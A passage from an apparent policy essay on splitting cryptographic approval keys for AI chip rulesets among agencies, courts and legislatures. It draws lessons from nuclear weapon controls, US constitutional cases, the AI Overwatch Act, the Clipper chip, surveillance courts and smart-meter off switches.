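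The veto also applied only to Thor. Britain had bombers with nuclear weapons of its own, and the United States had thousands of other weapons that needed no British key. Similarly, if the government could buy itself chips without guarantee processors, a court with a policy key would have no veto over those chips.

### Orders given in advance

President Eisenhower allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains the documents. In the mid-1950s Eisenhower gave advance permission to use the weapons in the air defense of American territory, and in May 1957 he authorized broader instructions. Senior commanders, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe, could respond to a major attack if they had no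 time or no way to reach the president. The permission lasted only until they could reach him or his successor.

Eisenhower tightened the drafts himself. He worried that commanders might assume the authority through accident or misinformation, and thought that delegating to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". Yet the final text did not clearly limit nuclear use to responses to a nuclear attack. In Burr's example, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if a sudden conventional invasion of West Germany had overwhelmed American troops there.

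Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. For more than twenty years, the public did not know who could start a nuclear war. Historians first published references to the arrangement in the early 1980s, and the government released the instructions only in 2001, with parts still withheld.

A coded lock makes secret delegation harder because the commander also needs the code, but a president can still send the code in advance. Divided policy keys could make delegation more visible. If the approval rule is public and every chip enforces it, any delegation that adds a new signer has to appear in the chip's list of keys. A key holder could still secretly lend an existing key to a subordinate, and the chip couldn't detect this.

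### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, who served in a launch center in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had defeated the locks on its own Minuteman missiles by setting the unlocking code to eight zeros. By his account, the crews' checklist included making sure that the dials showed only zeros. He said this lasted until 1977 and that the command had cared more about launching quickly in a war than about preventing an unauthorized launch.

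In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. The public dispute rests on a former officer's detailed recollection and this official denial, so the question remains open. Declassified records show that the locks came late to this missile. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on fitting them until after a feasibility study, more than a year after Kennedy had ordered locks for the NATO weapons. The delay is consistent with reluctance somewhere in the system, but it isn't evidence of which codes anyone later used.

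If Blair is right, the two-person rule and the concurrence between centers were still in place, so a rogue launch would normally have needed four officers, but the lock would have added no protection. The organization it was supposed to restrain also set it, and the civilian leaders who believed in it had apparently not checked. A chip agency could similarly load several public keys and keep the private keys for itself. Outsiders would see five names on a list and could not tell that the agency held the private keys, unless each named key holder proved in public that they could sign with their own key.

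### Moscow, August 1991

On August 18, 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications. They announced the next day that he was ill and that a committee had taken over. The coup had collapsed by August 21.

The Soviet system had three briefcases for authorizing a nuclear launch, one each for the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff. During the August 1991 coup attempt, the plotters cut President Gorbachev's briefcase off from the network, so he could not use it. The defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters. The role of the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, is less clear.

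Accounts differ on whether the plotters could have launched anything. Some say a valid order needed the president's part, so isolating him also disabled the normal procedure. Others say the general staff had the codes and communications to send an order without him. By several accounts, senior commanders who opposed the coup, including the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, would not have obeyed. Much of this rests on later interviews and memoirs. *NC3 Decision Making*, by the historian Wellerstein (2019), takes nearly all its main examples from the United States, partly because that country has released far more documents than any other nuclear power.

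Whichever account is right, dividing the briefcases among three officials gave weak protection against a coup by insiders, because all three belonged to the same small leadership as the plotters. The minister who held one briefcase helped detain the president who held another. A coup of this kind resembles the domestic capture of policy keys much more than a theft or a rogue launch crew does.

### What a chip could borrow

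Nuclear controls are built mainly to stop subordinates, allies and thieves from using the weapons without the leader's approval. But people who fear that someone will seize control of a country's computing often fear the leader, or a faction around the leader. If policy keys copied the American arrangement, technicians and intruders could not easily misuse the chips, but the president could command them alone.

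The two systems also differ in what happens when someone refuses approval. A nuclear weapon stays inert without its code, which is almost always the desired outcome, but a hospital or newspaper may lose its computing if a chip's operating license lapses. Strict approval rules therefore suit nuclear weapons better than routine license renewals.

The need to decide within ten minutes justifies sole authority over a nuclear launch. It gives no reason for one person to control ordinary AI chip rulesets, because a limit on training runs can wait for weeks of debate. The same argument might apply to a sudden AI emergency, the case for which Dalrymple wanted very fast updates, so the rules for such emergencies need to be considered separately.

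Some of the engineering transfers well to AI chips, including the principle of building the lock into the device from the start. Wiesner argued for this in 1962 after seeing how awkward it was to fit locks to finished bombs, and the flexHEG design already does it. He wanted the lock built in so that the option to use it would always exist. That is also a reason for caution, because a later government would inherit the option too.

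The practice of keeping codes separate from weapons can be applied to AI chips with one change. A bomber crew has the weapon and a distant headquarters has the code, just as a data center has the chip and the key holders have the keys. But a PAL needs only one code, which one headquarters can hold. To guard against misuse by the headquarters itself, several institutions have to hold different keys, as the British and American governments did with Thor missiles.

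Independent confirmation is probably the most useful feature to borrow from Minuteman launch control. The second launch center has its own crew and receives its own copy of the order, so an intruder gains little by deceiving or threatening one crew. Key holders for chips should likewise receive each proposed ruleset through their own channels and check it with their own staff and equipment. They would also need the right, which Minuteman crews lack, to refuse a genuine order they think is wrong, and a small number of refusals should be enough to block it.

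## Dividing the keys among agencies, courts and legislatures

Suppose a country gives one policy key each to five institutions: a commerce department, a defense department, a cybersecurity agency, a court and the legislature. The first three are in the executive branch and answer to the same head of government, who may be able to dismiss their leaders. An approval rule that treats all five signatures alike can give that person more power than they would have if the five key holders were independent.

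Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of the five keyholders can approve a ruleset. Nine of the ten possible groups of three include the court, the legislature or both. The tenth consists of the three agencies, and the head of government needs only that group to get a ruleset approved. The court and the legislature couldn't prevent this even together, because blocking takes three refusals.

Under a 4-of-5 threshold, an executive that holds three keys needs at least one outside signer, and any two holders can block. But the executive can take its proposal to whichever outsider is more willing. Suppose the court and the legislature each have a 60 percent chance of refusing an abusive rule, independently of each other. The executive fails only if both refuse, and the chance of that is 36 percent. If each had a veto, the chance of stopping the rule would be 84 percent.

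The approval rule can provide those two vetoes only if it requires signatures from the court, the legislature and at least one agency. Like a 3-of-5 rule, this needs only three signatures, but the three agencies can no longer supply them all.

| Approval rule | Can the three agencies sign alone? | Who can block? |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | Yes | Any three holders |
| 4-of-5 | No, they need the court or the legislature | Any two holders |
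| 5-of-5 | No, they need both | Any one holder |
| One agency, the court and the legislature | No, they need both | The court, the legislature, or all three agencies together |

With separate signatures, the guarantee processor would keep a list of keys for each branch and check each list, a small change to the counting procedure that Petrie and Aarne describe. A threshold signature can produce the same result if some holders get more shares than others. For example, the court and the legislature could hold three shares each and three agencies one each, with seven of the nine shares required to sign. Any two branches would together hold only six shares, but the court, the legislature and any one agency would hold seven.

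This rule suits rulesets better than operating licenses, because it would also give the court and the legislature a veto over every renewal.

### Splitting the legislature's key between two parties

If the majority leader signs for the legislature and belongs to the head of government's party, the legislature's veto may be a weak check. One remedy is to split the key among the four majority and minority leaders of a two-chamber legislature. In a strict two-party system, each party would then hold two of the four shares, whoever won the last election.

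A 2-of-4 rule would let either party's two leaders sign for the legislature without the other party, even if their own party had just lost both chambers. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, for example, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January 2027, the two Republican minority leaders could still have supplied the legislature's signature, and a Republican president's agencies would then have needed only the court's signature.

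Under a 3-of-4 rule, any three signers include at least one leader from each party, so neither party can sign alone. Blocking a signature takes two refusals, so a party can veto if both its leaders refuse, but a single leader can't. The guarantee that both parties take part depends on the leaders being evenly split between them. That may not hold in a country with coalition governments, where the minority leader in one chamber might belong to a party that governs with the majority in the other.

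Three leaders' signatures are also a poor substitute for a vote, because the other members have no say. Instead, a clerk in each chamber could sign after a recorded vote. In the U.S. Congress, the presiding officers of both chambers similarly sign every bill that passes, and courts have accepted those signatures as conclusive proof of passage since *Field v. Clark* (1892).

### What each branch can competently certify

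Agencies can certify the technical side of a ruleset. Their engineers can test whether the program counts operations correctly, whether it closes a security flaw and whether it would stop a hospital's software from running. Certification by three agencies provides three independent tests only if each agency tests the ruleset in its own laboratory instead of relying on the same contractor's report.

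Courts are good at deciding whether the law permits a particular order. They can ask which statute allows the government to restrict a company's chips, whether the evidence supports the restriction and whether the company has had a chance to respond. They have no special ability to judge whether the limit on unlicensed training runs should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

A legislature should choose that limit, the uses that are exempt, and who pays for the delay. Legislatures are badly suited to decisions about one company, and the US Constitution forbids them from making some such decisions by banning bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. A statute capping training on one company's chips might fall under that ban if a court concluded that Congress meant it as punishment.

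These differences suggest different approval rules for different updates. The allocation below is an inference from what each branch does well, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| Kind of update | Signatures | Time limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ruleset | Two of three agencies, and the legislature | 14 days in the public log before it takes effect | Slow, and either side can block |
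| Action against one owner | One agency and the court | Expires after 30 days unless the court renews it | The judge may hear only the agency's evidence |
| Urgent security fix | All three agencies, and either the court or the legislature | Takes effect at once and expires after seven days without normal approval | A harmful rule can pass as a fix |

The court doesn't sign general rulesets in this scheme because nobody has brought a dispute for it to decide. An owner who objects could sue during the 14 days, and the court would need to be able to cancel the update, as described in the section on chip checks. The legislature has no role in actions against a single owner, which keeps elected politicians from deciding whose data center to switch off.

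The chip would have to recognize the kind of update itself. Requiring the court's signature on any file with a device list would not be enough, as the earlier cloud company example showed. Security fixes are harder still, because they change the program, and a changed program can do anything. The outside signer and the seven-day expiry limit the damage but do not prevent it.

### What the US Constitution allows

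In the United States, *INS v. Chadha* (1983) is an obstacle to giving the legislature a key. An immigration law let either chamber of Congress cancel the attorney general's decision not to deport someone. In 1975 the House used this power against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A single chamber therefore couldn't veto an executive decision, and three or four party leaders with a policy key would have even less claim to do so.

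A later case more closely resembles giving congressional leaders a key. Congress had leased two Washington airports to a regional authority on the condition that nine members of Congress, serving nominally as individuals, could veto its major decisions. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1991 by six votes to three. It reasoned that agents of Congress could not exercise the veto if it was an executive power, and that Congress had to pass a law if it was a legislative one.

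Giving the key to an official who works for Congress wouldn't solve the problem. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a budget law under which the comptroller general, the head of Congress's audit office, determined spending cuts that the president then had to order. Congress could remove the comptroller general by joint resolution. Seven of the nine justices voted to strike down the arrangement, and the majority held that Congress may not give the execution of a law to an officer it can remove this way. An auditor who exercised judgment over each ruleset would be in much the same position.

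Giving a court a key raises a different problem, because Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to actual cases and controversies. In 1793 the Supreme Court justices declined to answer legal questions from President Washington's government because no case was before them. A year earlier, several of them had objected to a law that had judges assess veterans' pension claims and let the secretary of war revise the results. A judge who approved every general ruleset in advance would be giving advice or helping to run a regulatory program, neither of which is normally a federal court's job.

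*Mistretta v. United States* (1989) leaves more room for judges to hold a key. The Court upheld, by eight votes to one, a commission that Congress had created to write sentencing guidelines, with federal judges in at least three of its seven voting seats. The judges on the commission were not acting as a court, and sentencing was already close to their work. Congress could cite this case to justify putting judges on a commission that held a policy key, but limits on training runs are much further from ordinary judicial work than prison sentences are. The president also appointed the sentencing commissioners and could remove them for cause, so a similar commission would be a weaker check on the president than a court.

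If the Supreme Court ruled the legislature's key unconstitutional, chips already in service would still reject any ruleset without the legislature's signature, because they enforce the approval rule mechanically. Removing the requirement would take an update, which might itself need that signature. Designers would therefore have to choose a fallback before the first chip left the factory.

### Approval by statute or by court order

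Congress can avoid the *Chadha* problem by approving rules in advance through ordinary legislation. A statute might let the agencies set the limit on training runs anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. The chips would store this range, and the agencies could sign changes within it. A limit outside the range would need another law, which would require either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

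Someone still has to turn the statute into a signature that a chip can check. A congressional clerk who only confirms that a bill has become law exercises no judgment, so *Bowsher* might not apply, but no American court appears to have ruled on such a key. Giving the key to the Archivist of the United States, who already receives and publishes new laws, would be legally safer. But the archivist belongs to the executive branch, so this would give another key to the branch that the split is supposed to restrain.

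Approval by statute also leaves Congress with little control afterwards. If the agencies chose an abusive limit within the permitted range, Congress would have to pass a new law to stop them, probably over the president's veto. Congress would keep more control if it authorized the range for only two years at a time and the agencies then had to ask for renewal. It could then end the power by not renewing it, which *Chadha* permits because the expiry date is itself part of a law.

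An order modeled on a search warrant would avoid most of the Article III objection when the government acts against one owner. The agency would apply to a judge, identify the chips and present evidence that the owner had broken a specific law. Judges have long issued warrants after hearing only the government, and federal appeals courts have rejected the argument that secret surveillance orders fall outside the judicial role. But switching off a data center does more immediate harm than most searches, so the owner should normally get a hearing beforehand, or within days afterward if the matter is urgent.

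Neither method covers urgent security fixes well. Under American law, a judge would have no dispute to decide, and Congress can't pass a bill overnight. The most likely lawful arrangement is a statute letting the agencies sign temporary fixes alone. That would remove the outside signature in the table above and leave automatic expiry as the main protection.

### Congressional review in the AI Overwatch Act

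The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a part in decisions about selling AI chips to China and other "countries of concern". Under existing law, the Commerce Department can allow or block advanced chip exports without consulting Congress, according to a Reuters explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Act deals with the department's export licenses and creates no policy keys, but it raises the same question of how a legislature can check an executive that controls access to chips.

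Versions of the bill differ on the most important point, the procedure for blocking a license. U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), which Representative Brian Mast introduced in the House, would require the department to send two committees each license application at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could stop the license by enacting a joint resolution within that time, and the bill would create a faster procedure for passing the resolution in both chambers. Mast's text for the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the resolution but left out the faster procedure. Senator Jim Banks's version, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), requires the notice and the waiting period but has no procedure for blocking a license.

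A joint resolution satisfies *Chadha* because it passes both chambers and goes to the president. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, notes that the House bill copies the system for reviewing major arms sales, and that no court has struck that system down. But the president can veto the resolution. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against sales under the arms review system, and none has blocked a sale.

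The timetable in Mast's texts would make success even less likely. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, which can use up 12 of the 30 days. That leaves 18 days for both chambers to pass the resolution and then override the veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The incoming Democratic majorities would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. The June text lengthens the notice to 60 days for applications that arrive between July 10 and September 7, but read literally, it still gives Congress only 30 days to enact the resolution.

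Congress has had more influence over arms sales through an informal practice in which the State Department shows proposed sales to the committees in confidence before the official notice. If a committee's chair or its senior minority member objects, the department generally waits and negotiates. This "hold" works rather like a policy key that any one of several legislators can withhold, but it is only a custom. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a hold and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Khawam warns that a law making holds binding could raise constitutional concerns, and doubts that the custom would develop for chips while the executive opposed the whole system.

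Mast's June text and Banks's bill would also ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern, with no waiver. Mast's original bill had no such ban. With a ban, Congress decides in advance by statute, which gives it much firmer control than reviewing licenses one at a time. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, endorsed a description of the bill as an attack on presidential authority. Khawam replies that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and that Congress has banned exports before. He still prefers review to a ban, because a ban can outlast the reasons for it.

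The last reports before the final text came out leave Congress's role uncertain. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks' office announced that the Senate's defense bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The announcement's summary lists certifications to Congress and an 18-month extension of the ban on the most advanced chips, but no joint resolution. In November, The Korea Times reported that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centers without endorsing the act (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

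The reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include both the act and the Chip Security Act in the final defense bill. Her unnamed sources described the changes as minimal. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and Congress still had to pass the bill. Eastland reported a ban of at least 18 months, which matches the Senate summary. If the rest of the final text also follows the Senate version, Congress will get information and a month's warning, but no special procedure for stopping a license.

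The act's route into law also shows that Congress has leverage through the defense bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted the military spending. Congress can attach a general rule to such a bill about once a year, but it can't do this for each license or ruleset.

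### The Clipper chip and Micali's trustees

The US government tried dividing keys within the executive branch with the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but left the police a way to listen. The government split each chip's unique 80-bit key into two parts and gave one to NIST, in the Commerce Department, and the other to an office in the Treasury. Either part alone revealed nothing about the key. To decrypt a suspect's calls, investigators had to certify to both offices that they had legal authority for the wiretap.

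This was a 2-of-2 split, which protected the keys against a thief or a corrupt clerk in one office. It gave much less protection against a president who wanted the keys, because both offices answered to him. The offices also relied on the investigators' certification and did not decide for themselves whether a wiretap was justified.

The chip also had a weakness. It sent each call with a data field that identified the chip and contained the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with both parts of the chip's key could read it. A 16-bit check value was meant to stop users from substituting a false field. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until one passed. With only 65,536 check values, this took less than an hour on average. The user could then encrypt calls that the government couldn't read, even with both parts of the chip's key. Few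 customers bought Clipper phones, and the government soon gave up on the plan.

Silvio Micali, a cryptographer at MIT, had proposed a more widely shared system in 1992, in *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems*. Users would create their own keys and divide them among several independent trustees, who would release their pieces only when the law required it. The system had to prevent users from handing over worthless pieces. With five trustees, for example, the user picks five random numbers that add up to the private key s, gives one to each trustee, and publishes each number multiplied by the fixed point B. Each trustee checks their number against its published point, much as key holders do with Feldman's technique, and anyone can check that the five points add up to the public key, s·B. Together these checks prove that the pieces make up the right key, though no trustee has seen it.

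Micali's method would let a country choose trustees from outside the executive, such as judges or private organizations, and confirm that each had a working piece of the key. The mathematics doesn't determine whom the government picks. Clipper could also have used trustees in separate branches, but its designers chose two offices in the executive branch.

Both systems also divided the power to read messages, and a trustee who wrongly releases an escrowed key exposes someone's calls. Policy keys would instead divide the power to give orders, so a key holder who wrongly signs a ruleset may stop a company from working the same day.

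### How often judges refuse a government request

Britain requires approval from two branches before its agencies can use their most intrusive surveillance powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister normally decides whether to issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve the decision before it takes effect. The commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, review whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. This arrangement, known as the double lock, is close to the rule suggested above for action against one owner.

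The law also lets a minister issue an urgent warrant immediately, but a commissioner must review it within three working days, and the warrant ends if the commissioner refuses to approve it. If a commissioner refuses a non-urgent warrant, the minister can take the case to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who leads the other commissioners. The prime minister appoints all the commissioners after senior judges and the justice minister recommend them. Commissioners rarely refuse warrants, but the count of refusals excludes applications that agencies revise or withdraw after a commissioner asks questions.

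In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved secret surveillance for national security since it was set up under a 1978 law. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from the federal district courts. How strict the court looks depends heavily on what one counts:

- From 1979 through 2012, the government reported more than 33,900 applications and 11 refusals, a rate of about 0.03 percent.
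- Over three months in 2013, the presiding judge found that 24.4 percent of the government's submissions had undergone substantive changes during the court's review.
- For 2018, the federal courts' administrative office counted 1,318 applications. The judges granted 985 as proposed, modified 261 (19.8 percent), refused 42 in part (3.2 percent) and refused 30 entirely (2.3 percent).

The newer count gives a higher refusal rate partly because it includes proposals the government withdrew after learning that a judge would not approve them. The 2018 figures may not match the court's current rates.

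A low refusal rate can come from a strict court or a lax one. Suppose officials draft 1,000 orders against chip owners, of which 100 are unjustified. Officials know that a strict judge would reject every unjustified order, so they drop 95 of them before applying. The judge then refuses 5 of 905 applications, or 0.55 percent, and approves no unjustified orders. A lax judge notices only one unjustified order in 20, so officials submit all 1,000. The judge refuses 5, or 0.5 percent, and approves the other 95 unjustified orders.

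Outsiders learn much more by checking approved applications against the underlying evidence. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four surveillance applications concerning Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, all of which judges had approved. He then reviewed other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25 whose supporting files he could check. The department later judged that only a few of those errors mattered to the outcome. Even so, the audits point to a weakness that refusal rates would not reveal: judges who hear only the government depend on the facts it chooses to give them.

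A court with a policy key would have the same weakness if it heard only from an agency. Whenever the chips' owner can't be present, an independent lawyer with access to the same evidence could argue against the agency. The court could also publish how many draft orders agencies withdrew or changed, and an outside auditor could test a random sample of approved orders each year.

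## When key holders refuse to sign or lose their keys

A court that refuses to sign an unjustified order is using its key as intended. But the chip can detect only that a signature is missing, not whether the court objects to the order, has lost its key or wants something in exchange. Any split that lets a key holder block abusive orders therefore also lets a careless or hostile holder block legitimate ones.

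### How many can approve and how many can block

Suppose t of n key holders must sign, and b of them refuse. That leaves n - b who might sign, and approval becomes impossible once n - b is smaller than t. The smallest blocking set therefore has n - t + 1 members. (Aarne and Petrie put it at n - t, which is one too few. If two of five holders refuse under a 3-of-5 rule, the other three can still sign.)

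The number of holders needed to approve and the number needed to block always add up to one more than the total number of holders, which is six when there are five holders. The table assumes that in a given year each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of falling under a faction's control and a separate 5 percent chance of losing their key or refusing to sign anything.

| Approval rule | Holders who can approve | Holders who can block | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
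|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 percent | 0.003 percent |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12 percent | 0.12 percent |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003 percent | 23 percent |

Real key holders are less independent than this, but the pattern holds. A 5-of-5 rule makes capture almost impossible and leads to deadlock in nearly one year out of four.

Adding holders can lower both risks. Under a 4-of-7 rule, approving and blocking each take four holders, and on the same assumptions each risk falls to about 0.02 percent. However, a country may struggle to find seven institutions that are really independent. Aarne and Petrie add that a larger group decides more slowly. If everyone must agree, the holder most willing to accept risk limits how strict the rules can become.

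### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, locked itself out of the results of its 2025 election. The vote was to fill seven board posts, with online voting planned from October 13 to November 14 (IACR, 2025). The IACR used Helios, a system that encrypts ballots and lets outsiders verify the count. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and Helios needed all three parts to produce a result. This was meant to stop any two trustees from working out the result or reading individual votes by themselves. *WTF*, from the German news site heise online, observes that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

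One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his private key. The other two had already supplied their parts, which were useless without his. On November 21 the IACR (2025) announced that it could not recover the election result, blaming "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It voided the election and scheduled a new one, with the same candidates and voters, to run until December 20. Yung resigned as trustee.

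The association also said it would switch to a 2-of-3 threshold and give the trustees a written procedure. One lost key would then no longer cause a lockout, but two corrupt trustees could decrypt the votes without the third, which the original design was meant to prevent. If each trustee had a 5 percent chance of losing their key, the chance of another lockout would fall from 14 percent to 0.7 percent. If each also had a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that corrupt trustees could decrypt the votes would rise from 0.0125 percent to 0.7 percent.

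The IACR could recover because its members could vote again, but a country whose chips had five permanent public keys and a 5-of-5 rule would have no similar way to recover.

Helios made the problem easy to diagnose, because a public page showed which trustees had supplied their parts. A policy key system could have a similar page for each proposed ruleset. Key holders could also sign a harmless test message every month, so that the others would discover a lost key before they needed it.

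### What chips do when their permission runs out

If three of five key holders stop signing and the current ruleset expires on June 30, how much power they have depends on what the chips do on July 1.

If the chips stop when their ruleset expires, the three can shut down the country's governed computing by refusing to sign a new one. They don't have to agree on a rule of their own, and they can demand almost anything in return for their signatures. The sooner rulesets expire, the sooner the three can carry out this threat.

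If the chips keep the old rules, the three can only freeze policy, which helps anyone who likes the current rules. Unchanged rules may also become weaker, because better algorithms could eventually make models below an old computing limit dangerous, as Aarne and Petrie note. Without an expiry date, owners also have less reason to install updates. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that quietly delays a stricter update until its rivals have installed it. A well-connected cloud company could do the same to its competitors.

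If the chips fall back to a baseline ruleset, the three can block only the larger uses. The baseline Petrie and colleagues propose would still allow any work on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, as well as permanently approved work, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place.

A small cluster could do a lot of everyday work with far less computation than the largest training runs need. Petrie and Aarne put the peak speed of an H100 at about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. If the baseline allowed clusters of 64 such chips, one cluster would need about 25 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hospital could keep analysing scans during a deadlock, while a company training a leading model would have to stop.

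The chips would have to verify that their cluster was small. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor receives a map of which devices will exchange data, then encrypts its output so that only those devices can read it. To do this, it needs their public keys, which it can either request from an outside governance system, along with permission to connect, or look up in a table stored on the device. A baseline would have to use the stored table, because otherwise whoever ran the governance system could shut down small clusters too by not answering.

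A baseline can also be too generous. An owner with many small clusters could train several models separately and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than training one large model, but it would get around part of the limit. They also warn that a permanently approved model may turn out to be dangerous years later.

They point out that if the authorities approved most popular models, most chips that only run finished models could operate without a license. A blocking set would then have little power over existing services. It could still refuse to approve newer models, so this protection would weaken as the approved models became outdated.

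### Letting fewer holders extend the old rules

Aarne and Petrie combine these options in a scheme for states. Every approver must sign a new ruleset, which then lasts for perhaps three months. If they can't agree on the next one, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current one. If nobody extends it, the chips lock down or fall back to a baseline. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions.

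The extension is meant to keep one approver from coercing the others by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie particularly worry that a state could bypass the restrictions on its own chips, then refuse to sign anything and wait for everyone else's chips to stop. A domestic agency could do the same without a technical workaround if the law exempted its data centers. A defense department with exempt chips would lose little in a shutdown that stopped companies and universities, so it could hold out longer than the other key holders.

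The scheme works badly if it treats the three agencies, the court and the legislature from the previous section alike. Suppose all five must sign a new ruleset and any three can extend the old one. The three agencies can then extend it as many times as they like without the court or the legislature. They can also refuse to extend it, and the other two don't have enough signatures to do so. A head of government who controls the agencies can therefore choose between freezing the rules and shutting down the chips, while the court and the legislature can only veto new rules.

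It would be better to count branches and let any two of the three extend the rules. No single branch could then keep the old rules going or cause a shutdown. Two branches together could still threaten the third, a problem Aarne and Petrie also see with three blocs of states. In the United States, this arrangement would face the constitutional objections to giving Congress or a court a key.

An extension can do harm even though it changes no rules. Suppose all five holders accept a harsh 90-day ruleset during a crisis because they expect it to end. If three of them can keep extending it, it can last far longer than the other two intended. The original file should therefore limit the number of extensions, and the chip should enforce that limit.

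The section on chip checks described how a few holders could secretly extend an old ruleset for their friends. A single agency could do this if an extension needed only one signature. A chip could guard against this by accepting an extension only if it comes with a recent statement from the public log's witnesses that no newer ruleset exists. The agency would then have to corrupt enough witnesses as well.

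Some people might want key holders to have this hostage-taking power. Aarne and Petrie consider accepting the veto so that AI development continues only with every major party's consent. They think this is more practical if the veto covers chips used to develop AI, while chips that run finished models in critical services keep a baseline level of operation. A legislature could then refuse to sign to win concessions from the executive, as it does with the budget, without closing hospitals. But the agencies could also refuse to sign to win concessions from the legislature.

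### Off switches in electricity meters

Electricity companies faced a similar problem when they began installing smart meters with remote off switches. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010) that an attacker who took over the control center could cut power to millions of homes, then change the meters' keys so that the company couldn't restore it.

Anderson and Fuloria first considered putting the public keys of all six British energy companies in every meter. If one company's key were stolen, its customers could sign up with another company, which would order their meters to restore the supply. But a thief with the second company's key could take over the first company's meters in the same way. They therefore suggested that a takeover should require two companies, or one company and the regulator.

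The regulator's equipment could also limit takeovers to a few thousand a day, which would slow both a thief and the rescue. In their example, the attacked company has four million customers, and moving them all at 4,000 a day would take 1,000 days. An override for mass recovery would be faster, but a thief would want to use it too.

A licensing office for AI chips could use the same kind of limit. A million chips with 90-day licenses need about 11,000 renewals a day, so the office could set its signing device to issue only slightly more than that. This would stop someone who briefly controlled the device from licensing a huge secret stockpile at once. It would not help if key holders refused to renew licenses, because it only caps how many are issued. The closest substitute in that case is long licenses with staggered renewal dates, so that chips would lose their licenses gradually.

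Anderson and Fuloria also wanted meters to give customers about 14 days' notice before a switch to prepayment. They noted that many prepaid meters have a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours, which a customer can release by pressing a button. An AI chip could similarly keep running under its current ruleset for 14 days after its license expired, to give the owner time to go to court. Anderson and Fuloria rejected a permanent "on" switch for meters because criminals could use it to steal electricity. A permanent "on" switch for chips would also go too far, because owners could use it to ignore every rule.

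Anderson and Fuloria preferred raising a customer's price for two hours to cutting off the supply when electricity was scarce, but they warned that a high enough price would quickly use up a prepaid customer's credit and act as another off switch. The closest equivalent for AI chips is to slow them down instead of stopping them. Slowing a chip to a thousandth of its normal speed would be much like switching it off, so designers would need to set a minimum speed that no ruleset could lower.

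### Backup keys and deputies

A lost Shamir share is easy to replace if enough others remain. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the shares were 12, 0 and 5. Holder 2's point is halfway between the other two, so holders 1 and 3 can compute the missing share as (12 + 5)/2 = 17/2, which is 0 modulo 17. They could also falsely claim that holder 2 had lost the share and give it to an ally. In a 3-of-3 scheme, two holders can't compute the third share. With separate signatures, nobody can recreate a lost key from the others, so the key must be restored from a backup or replaced on the chip's key list.

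Anderson and Fuloria proposed that each meter carry a second public key from its manufacturer. The matching private key might sit in a bank vault, and the energy regulator would have to apply to a court to get it. If someone stole the manufacturer's main key, the backup key could be used to approve a new one.

A vault holding all five key holders' backups would be an obvious target, because anyone who opened it would have every policy key that a 5-of-5 rule requires. The government might control the regulator and be able to pressure the court. It would be safer for each institution to split its own backup among its people, so that restoring the court's key, for example, took two of three senior judges.

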